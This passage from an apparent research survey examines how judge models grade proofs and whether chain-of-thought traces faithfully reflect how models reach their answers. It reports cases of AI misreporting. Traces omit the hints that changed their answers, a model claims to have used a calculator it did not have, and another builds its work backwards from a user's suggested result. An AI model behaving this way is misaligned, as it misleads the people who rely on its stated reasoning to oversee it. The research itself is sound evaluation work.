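| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 55% |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right verdict, it almost always identified the right error too, while GPT-4o usually didn't. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that the best models are close to the maximum score, which leaves little room for a gap.

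That ceiling explains most of the pattern. Gemini failed the full task on 6% of the proofs and o3 failed it on 18%. On the proofs it failed, Gemini still gave the right verdict half the time and o3 slightly more than half, which is about what guessing would produce. Gemini, the stronger model, had a smaller gap because it failed less often, but when it did fail, its verdicts were no more informative than o3's.

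In competition mathematics, the gap between right answers and fully justified ones is also small for the best model. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a right answer with a complete justification on 93.4% of 382 problems, so it could have given a right answer with an incomplete argument on at most 6.6%. This limit is approximate because a judge model checked the solutions, and the team estimated from a sample of 200 that about 6.5% of its decisions were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on only 60.7% of the problems, so its gap could be as large as 39.3%.

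The gap reappears on harder tasks, as in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. On the research-level problems, GPT-5.4 also did far better on short answers than on complete proofs. The gap therefore seems to depend on how hard a task is for the model, so a small gap on easy questions is weak evidence that the gap is also small on questions the model only sometimes gets right.

### How well judge models agree with experts

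Because expert grading is expensive, most testers use judge models. Dekoninck and colleagues tested them on 292 of their proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority grade was used. Two human judges agreed with each other at about the same rate, 90.4%. Grading the whole set with GPT-5 cost $118, or about 40 cents a proof.

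These percentages are easy to overrate because only 36% of the proofs in the set were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the experts 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 61.4% of the time. Three of the four models that judged their own proofs were less accurate on those than on other models' proofs. For example, o3 was right about 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by the other three models.

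Agreement rates also don't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven judge models with their experts and found that several were much too lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, DeepSeek-V3 up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max up to 0.30, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, it must have passed at least about 70% of the ones they failed.

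A judge can also be too strict. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 accepted only 8 of 197 incorrect olympiad proofs but rejected 33 of 153 correct ones (21.6%). When it also had formal evidence about each proof, it wrongly rejected only 14 and still wrongly accepted 8. It correctly rejected the other 189 incorrect proofs, but it put the first error in the wrong place in 43 of them, so its reasons for rejecting those 43 may have been wrong.

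*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that models' balanced accuracy in judging proofs ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones, so a judge can't gain by always giving the more common verdict. The smaller open models accepted flawed proofs more often and were less consistent when asked again. But one of the prompts made models reject more correct proofs, so leniency depends partly on the instructions.

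### Flawed solutions with right answers

A judge model that can solve a problem can easily grade a solution by working out the answer and checking whether the solution contains it. This works when right answers come from sound reasoning, but it misses solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which are the ones a test of reasoning is meant to find.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of such cases called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took school and competition mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways while keeping the answer:

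- They deleted a fact from the problem, so that the solution relies on information nobody gave.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They removed an essential step.
- They had a model write a circular solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions. Nine models graded them from 0 to 3 using a rubric and six examples. A grade of 3 meant the solution had no flaws, so any lower grade counted as detecting the flaw. The models also solved the original problems, graded the unaltered solutions, and graded solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. Sun and colleagues gave 195 people the same tasks, using only the easier school problems.

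| | Solving the problem | Accepting a sound solution | Rejecting a flawed solution with a wrong answer | Rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

The oldest OpenAI model in the study, o1, scored the 25.2%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. So GPT-5 gave full marks to nearly half of the flawed solutions to problems it could solve almost perfectly. People were only about 6 percentage points worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems.

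The comparison with people needs some care because they solved only 81% of the problems, so their accuracy had less room to drop when they graded solutions. They also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any model, so some of their success in catching flawed solutions came from being more inclined to reject solutions in general. Claude Fable 5 graded both sound and flawed solutions more accurately than people did, even though its set included harder problems. Most of the other models did worse than people on the flawed solutions.

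### What counts as a flaw

The models mostly detected circular reasoning, but many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. People also did poorly on missing steps, scoring close to chance. One problem with a missing step describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The solution correctly says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then that the stops are 25 miles apart, but doesn't show the subtraction of 15 from 40. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks because the writer had evidently done the subtraction.

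Many teachers would do the same. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to forgive skipped steps that follow without much reasoning, so this solution might have passed their test. But Sun and colleagues' rubric lists logical leaps among the errors that should lower the score, and in one of the examples, a solution with its steps in the wrong order gets 1 out of 3. So the models failed to apply the rubric they had, whether or not it was too strict.

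Their main example of circular reasoning is also arguable. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and similar nonsense. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, partly by crediting it with an equation the writer never wrote. But the solution also includes the statement that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. This is true and establishes the answer, though a strict teacher would still want to see the calculation.

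### How the answer sways the verdict

Disputes about the rubric can't fully explain the results, because Sun and colleagues also found that the right answer itself affected the grade. For each of four open-weight models, they took flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. This reversed the verdict in 50.5% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 69.8% for GPT-oss-20B, 80.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and 87.3% for Qwen3-235B.

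In a second version of the experiment, the researchers left the right answer in the text but replaced the model's internal states at the answer's position with states recorded from the altered solution. This changed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, about as often as changing the text did. Replacing the states in just one layer changed 14% to 47% of verdicts.

So the answer clearly influences the verdict, but it's less clear that a right answer made the models neglect the reasoning. Adding 1 to the answer introduces a real error. A model that accepted the bike solution despite the missing subtraction would be right to reject it once it puts the stops 26 miles apart. Qwen3-4B also still accepted about half of the solutions after the change, when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, so a right answer can't have been the only thing that misled it. Sun and colleagues also conclude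 that the answer is one cause among several.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to tell from a model's internal states whether the reasoning was valid. On GPT-oss-20B, a probe reached about 89% accuracy on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but fell below 50% on flawed solutions that it had accepted as valid. They take this to mean that right answers corrupt the model's representation of validity. But the probe was trained only on cases where the model's verdict was right, so it may have learned to predict the verdict, and would then fail whenever the model did. A probe that was also trained on the wrongly accepted solutions still did little better than chance on them, which is stronger evidence that the model had no clear internal signal of the flaw.

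Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, had similar trouble. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. When a step is missing, every remaining step may still be true, so a grader that gives too little weight to earlier steps will find no step to mark down.

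### A procedure for using judge models

These results support hiding the final answer until the judge has graded the steps, as Chu and colleagues did with their annotators. Hiding the official solution as well should reduce accuracy only slightly. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judge models the solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points, and no model gained more than 4.7.

Hiding the answer won't remove the bias completely, because a strong judge can still solve the problem itself. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in the judges' written reasoning, although the model that classified that reasoning agreed with human annotators only about three quarters of the time. They didn't test whether grading improves when the answer is hidden, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

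The judge should grade both the separate steps and the whole argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing inferences that they reject when shown them alone. The judge may therefore catch errors it would otherwise miss if it sees each step with only the statements that step relies on. But grading steps separately can't reveal a missing step, so the judge must also check that the steps lead to the conclusion. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the solution.

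Asking the judge to point to the first error makes its verdict easier to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares each error reported by an automatic checker with the errors expert referees found in the same proof. A report counts only if it identifies the same specific defect, such as a false statement or missing condition, so a checker gets no credit for rejecting a bad proof over a fault that isn't there.

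Finally, testers need expert labels on a sample of solutions to measure how often the judge misses flaws and how often it invents them. They can then correct the overall rate:

estimated share flawed = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Without formal evidence, GPT-5.4 detected 95.9% of the incorrect olympiad proofs and wrongly flagged 21.6% of the correct ones. If it flagged 40 of 100 similar proofs, the estimated share of flawed proofs, corrected for these error rates, would be (0.40 − 0.216) ÷ (0.959 − 0.216), or about 25%. The uncorrected 40% would overstate that share by more than half.

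This correction works only if the sample resembles the solutions under test. In the VAIR results, GPT-5 caught at least 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 52% of those with right answers. A tester who measured its detection rate on wrong answers, then used it to look for bad reasoning behind right ones, would find only about half of the flawed solutions. The sample should therefore consist of solutions with right answers, and testers should collect a new one when they change the judge, the prompt or the type of problem. Ren and colleagues' detector for solution hacking also needs this kind of correction.

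### What a computer-checked proof settles

In formal mathematics, testers don't need a human or a model to judge the reasoning. The model being tested writes its proof in a language with exact rules, and a program checks whether each step follows from the premises or earlier steps, regardless of how confident the writing sounds or how well regarded the model is. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises.

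A proof checker's rejection is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than an acceptance, because a checker can reject sound reasoning over a small error. On one set of easy logic problems, a strict checker accepted 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, while a version that Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed to allow small errors accepted 94%. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 validly inferred C from "A and C" but cited the rule for extracting the left half of the statement instead of the right, which made the proof incorrect under the rules.

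The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the original question. For the Nabbes question, someone would have to turn the text into premises, such as "Nabbes wrote *Hannibal and Scipio*" and "Nabbes studied at Exeter College". The proof from those premises is trivial. The hard part is recognising that the "Thomas" in sentence five is the playwright in sentence one, and that happens before the checker runs. If the model gets a premise wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of a false answer.

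An accepted proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The model might have reasoned from the premises, remembered a published proof, or tried combinations of rules until one worked. It might have guessed the conclusion first and built the argument afterwards. The checker would accept the same proof in every case, because it examines only the finished text.

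## Finding out whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model can reach an answer before it writes anything and then write a sound argument for it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that written reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to the answer just because it comes first.

Faithfulness involves two questions, which need different experiments. The first is whether the answer depends on the trace. Researchers test this by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. The second is whether the trace mentions what the answer depended on. To test this, researchers need to know one of the causes in advance, so they usually plant one. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, it might favour an option because a professor recommended it, write a bogus argument that omits the recommendation,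 and then base its answer on that argument.

### Altering the trace

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 traces per question. They altered the traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
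- They replaced the whole trace with dots.
- They paraphrased the trace.

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Dots in place of a trace did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace did not come just from the extra computation. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the model was not relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

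The low figures partly reflect how easy the questions were. On the easiest science set, the model got 96% right both with and without a trace, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most 8% of questions. On AQuA, by contrast, the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. A model can look unfaithful just because it is accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* makes this objection in its title. The same objection applies to Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models reasoned less faithfully on most tasks.

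Answers can depend on the trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the traces raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on them more than in any other question set except AQuA. The traces must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as they corrected.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect of difficulty more directly. They took questions that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The alterations included changing a number and confidently asserting a wrong answer.

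| Questions | Accuracy before any alteration | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of change doesn't explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on school arithmetic.

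Jia and Mu conclude that traces on easy questions are decorative, since the model reaches the right answer despite the error. This conclusion is too strong, because the model kept writing after the altered step. If it recalculated the number correctly in the rest of the trace, the answer may have depended on that recalculation. A reasoning model they tested followed the planted errors much less often than Gemma did, but it may have been reading its trace more carefully rather than ignoring it. They could not reliably tell these cases apart. The judge model labelled between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as silently ignoring the error, depending on its instructions.

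The figure for hard questions may also be too high. Human annotators reviewed a sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases that a simple rule had classed as following the error, and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps. This is the study from Northeastern University and Berkeley behind the widely quoted figure that 30% to 60% of a model's "thinking" barely affects its answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much this shifted the model's probability of giving its original final answer. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too:

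score = ½ × (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement is included because a step can look useless when an earlier step contains the same information. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning an average shift of at most half a percentage point. On competition mathematics, nearly 30% of steps were decorative for Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B.

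These shares probably include some steps that the solution needed. The researchers asked the model to guess the final result immediately after each step, so a step that sets up an equation may barely affect that guess even if later steps depend on it. A check that finds no mistake will also score low, although it would have mattered if there had been one. But some checks did have no effect on the answer. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer.

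Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones. This is better evidence that many steps add little, because the model had the rest of the trace when it answered. It doesn't show that the model could have skipped writing the deleted steps. If one step works out that a product is 24 and the next uses the 24, a tester can delete the first without changing the answer, but the model may have needed to write it to get to the second.

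### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the answers differ when only the unmentioned bias has changed, something outside the stated reasoning must have affected them.

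Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this to reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, the answer in a piece of metadata, and code that appeared to show how a grader would mark the question. They counted only cases in which the hint changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

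Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. Rates also varied by kind of hint, from 53.9% for a user's opinion to 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

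Some of the variation depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods of classification to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Another comparison used keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that the thinking is much longer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword, and that answers leave out most of the thinking in any case. Under either explanation, someone who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

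In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests treat an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. Any explanation in words must leave out most of a model's computation, and a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the trace false. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. Replacing these traces with dots then changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60%. So some answers depended on traces that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. But a bogus argument for the professor's option could pass this test too, since deleting it might also change the answer.

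Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces are often merely incomplete. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. A user normally reads only one trace. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, so those omissions look more systematic. Lack of space is also unlikely to explain the omissions in larger models, because Chen and colleagues found that traces that did not acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did.

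### Changing the text

Researchers can also change the text instead of the trace, which works even if the model writes no reasoning. Suppose a tester makes three changes to the text for the Nabbes question. The first replaces Exeter College with Merton College in sentence five. The second names an invented person, Henry Colby, as the author in sentence one. The third adds a sentence, just before sentence five, stating that an actor in the play was educated at Oriel College. The table gives the answer each route would produce.

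| Version of the text | Careful reading | Memory | First sentence with "educated at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exeter | Exeter | Exeter |
| College changed to Merton | Merton | Exeter | Merton |
| Author changed to Henry Colby | The text doesn't say | Exeter | Exeter |
| Actor's education added | Exeter | Exeter | Oriel |
| College changed and actor's education added | Merton | Exeter | Oriel |

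All three routes give the same answer to the original question, but each gives a different answer to the last version. The tester still needs the version with Colby, because a model might ignore the first sentence and assume the question is about whoever the text mostly discusses. Such a model would answer like a careful reader in every other version, but it would still answer "Exeter" when Colby is the author.

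The instructions should allow the model to answer that the text doesn't give the answer. Otherwise, a model that has read the Colby version carefully may fall back on memory and appear to have used nothing else. The model might also reasonably infer a misprint, since the text names one author and then describes another man's life. The tester should also try the actor's sentence after sentence five, because a word-matcher might pick the last matching sentence instead of the first.

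A contrast set is a group of nearly identical items with different right answers, like a pair of claims in NoCha. A model usually gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly. On the first four versions in the table, a model using either memory or word-matching would get two right, which would earn 50% if the items were scored separately but zero if they were scored as a set. As with SCOP's exact matching, though, a model that reads well loses all the credit for a single mistake.

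Contrast sets detect only the shortcuts that their designers thought of. They also rely on the model using the same method each time, but it might answer the original question from memory and read closely only when the text contradicts what it memorized.

Removing evidence avoids having to invent new facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for how much a claim depends on a cited document:

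attribution score = probability of the claim with the document − probability without it

If a model gives "Exeter College" a probability of 0.95 with sentence five and 0.90 without it, the score is only 0.05. The model could answer without the sentence, but it may still have used the sentence when it was there and relied on memory only after the tester removed it. If two sentences name the college, removing only one may not change the probability, so the tester has to remove both. A high score is easier to interpret but, like a closed-book test, doesn't distinguish careful reading from word-matching.

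### Citations chosen after the answer

A model may produce its citations after reaching its answer, as it may with the supporting sentences in SCOP. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* tested for this in Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The researchers took a short phrase from an answer, typically two to four words, and appended it to another document. They then repeated the question to see whether the model would cite that document for the phrase.

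The model did so in 12% of cases when the document was random, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. A stray phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support a claim about penguins, so the model was probably choosing at least some citations by matching words.

A planted phrase misled one model 57% of the time in the kind of document where it was most effective. The study summarises this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, and *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure for current systems in general, but it is not the share of ordinary citations that the model chose after answering.

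*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the experiment with a control, subtracting the rate at which a model cites the document without the planted phrase. The control makes little difference for a relevant but uncited document, since the model had not cited it before, but a great deal for a document that the answer already cites elsewhere. If any citation of that document counts, the phrase appeared to work on a small open model 79% to 90% of the time. Without the phrase, however, the model cited the document 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected documents it was already citing.

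When the researchers added the phrase to a relevant document that the model had not cited, the model then cited that document in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a dataset based on other web pages. Across the three Wikipedia datasets, this happened for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words from the answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

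This shows that word overlap can determine a citation, but not where the answer came from, since the model may have learned about Ledger from the article and then attached the wrong label. An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the document either. A model that answers from memory and then searches carefully for a document that agrees would pass the test every time.

### Tracing a two-step answer inside a model

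The most direct evidence of how a model reached an answer comes from examining its computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the right answer, Austin, in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

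To find out, the researchers built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million features, components that often correspond to recognisable concepts such as "Texas" or "capital". They mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The map describes the replacement, so they then tested its predictions in the real model:

1. They suppressed the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features became less active, and the model named other state capitals.
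2. They suppressed the features for "say a capital", and the model gave words that weren't capitals.
3. They replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The third result is the strongest, because a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should not switch its answer to the capital of California. But the map also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The two-step route and the shortcut operated together, so there may be no single answer to which one the model "really" used.

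*ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such features, examined the same question in Llama 3.1 8B. Altering a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, compared with about 97% when the researchers altered groups that had little effect. Altering a group related to capital cities made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. This fits a two-step process in which the model identifies the state and then its capital, with the alteration disrupting the second step. The 52.7% probability of "Austin" after the first alteration could come from a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or from the alteration not removing everything about Texas.

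Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude's written reasoning with the computation behind it. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude computed the square root of 64, as its written reasoning stated, and kept to the right answer when the user suggested a different one. Claude cannot directly compute the cosine of 23,423. When asked for it, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When asked to multiply that cosine by 5, with the user suggesting that the result was 4, Claude divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine and as a step towards the answer.

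Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases it explained only a small fraction of the model's computation. They also chose which cases to publish, so we can't tell from them how often models reason in two steps or work backwards.

Another limitation, which matters particularly for reading, is that the method doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word's position to another. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given. A model has to move information between distant words to connect the playwright in sentence one with the "Thomas" in sentence five, so the method would miss much of what a reading test measures. In the Dallas example, the model had no text to read and recalled both facts from training.

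### How much a trace tells the reader

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thinks people should stop treating traces as records of reasoning. Much of the argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) rests on how developers train reasoning models. Developers typically reward right answers and put no direct pressure on the text that precedes them, so that text only has to make the right answer more likely, not form an argument a person could follow. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares this text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

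Kambhampati and colleagues claim that the text can help the model without being meaningful to the reader. The best support for this claim comes from the same laboratory's work on mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to find paths through grids, with and without traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. A program can check every step of such a trace. Quanta Magazine reports that replacing the correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't reduce performance. Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still found the right path.

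These results show that a trace need not mean anything, but they are weaker evidence about language models answering questions in English. Those models learned from human writing, in which the words of an argument usually bear on its conclusion. The evidence on meaningless filler is also mixed. Quanta Magazine cites a 2024 study from New York University in which dots worked as well as a readable trace, but dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. So a model can use meaningless text under some conditions, but this doesn't show that it ignores the content of ordinary text.

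The strongest case for reading traces comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published this evidence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR argues that the usual hints are too simple, because a model can use "the answer is A" without needing to write about it. METR therefore added clues of varying complexity to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model was very unlikely to get them right without the clue.

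For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to work it out without writing out its reasoning. Among 21,272 responses involving clues that the models could not use without writing, it found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier hint tests, because a trace that shows the calculation passes even if the model says the numbers came from a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting that they used the clue, even when the clue was complex.

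METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, so a trace can contain evidence that a model used a clue without stating it. These rates may be too high. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The cases with clues also involved problems the model couldn't solve, while the others involved problems it sometimes could, and o3 may have detected that difference.

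Jia and Mu draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar effect of difficulty. They argue that the trace is uninformative on easy tasks, and that the model follows its errors on hard ones before anyone can intervene. The second problem matters for a system that acts as it reasons, but much less when a person can read the trace before relying on the answer.

A reading test should therefore ask each question once without letting the model write a trace. A current model could probably answer the Nabbes question that way, so its trace, however well argued, would be poor evidence of how it reached the answer. The altered texts would be better evidence. If accuracy is much lower without the trace, as it might be for a question that draws on many chapters of a novel, the answer probably depends on what the model wrote.

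OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check the argument in the summary, but they can't run these tests on the original trace.

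## Training models on answers or on reasoning

A model's training partly determines how far a tester can trust its written reasoning. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a question, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the solutions with right answers more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, a model that remembers that Nabbes studied at Exeter College and writes a bogus argument for it earns the same reward as one that reaches the answer by careful reading.

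### Why rewarding answers can still favour sound reasoning

Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding answers may improve reasoning indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem about GRPO, the training algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores each solution by how far its reward lies above or below the average for its group. Let *p* be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. Apart from a scaling factor, the average scores are

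correct reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)

incorrect reasoning: −*p*(α − β)

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes correct reasoning more likely.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, and 30 of them are sound. Of the sound solutions, 27 reach the right answer, as do 14 of the 70 unsound ones. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.41. Subtracting that average gives each right answer a score of +0.59 and each wrong one −0.41. The sound solutions then average (27 × 0.59 − 3 × 0.41) ÷ 30, or +0.49, and the unsound ones average −0.21.

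But the 14 lucky solutions still score +0.59 each. This does little harm if they came from 14 different accidents. It matters more if 10 of them came from remembering the answer, and memory was right every time. Solutions from memory then average +0.59, so training strengthens memory even more than sound reasoning. Once the other unsound solutions have disappeared, the only methods left are sound reasoning, which works 90% of the time, and memory, which always works. β is then greater than α, and training starts to favour memory.

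Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as the model loses its false associations. They acknowledge that their assumption can fail, in which case training may reinforce a bias that happens to produce right answers. The theorem therefore eases the concern that training will reinforce lucky guesses, but not the concern that it will reinforce reliable shortcuts.

A model trained on answers also stops learning from a question once all its solutions reach the right answer. Every solution then earns the average reward and so scores zero, even if its argument is bad.

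### Reasoning before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on the answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the AIME, an American competition. Given enough attempts, the original model found the right answer to at least as many problems as the trained one. Other researchers had taken such results to mean that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

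The result changed when Wen and colleagues required at least one attempt to have both a right answer and correct reasoning, as judged by a smaller model. The trained model then stayed ahead of the original however many attempts each had. The original model had reached some of its right answers by accident. Asked for a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus, for example, it assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square and still got the right answer, 480. Training made less difference on two easier sets of problems and none on a set with many physics questions.

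They also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of right answers that had correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 400 steps, the model got most of its training questions right almost every time, but on the median question only about 70% of those right answers had correct reasoning.

These results depend on the judge, which checked each solution three times. Judge models tend to miss flaws when the answer is right, so 70% may be too high. The trained model might also have learned to write solutions that only look sounder. This is less of a concern because the judge was not used in training, so training did not reward the model for passing its checks.

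Wen and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the original model on solutions from different stages of the run, and copies trained on later solutions got more answers right. The later solutions were therefore more useful to learn from, but this doesn't establish that they were valid.

### How many flaws remain

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 146 competition problems, each with a definite answer, from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Both models were trained with rewards for right answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, looking for guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, miscalculation and other faulty logic. Each label went through three rounds of review by different people.

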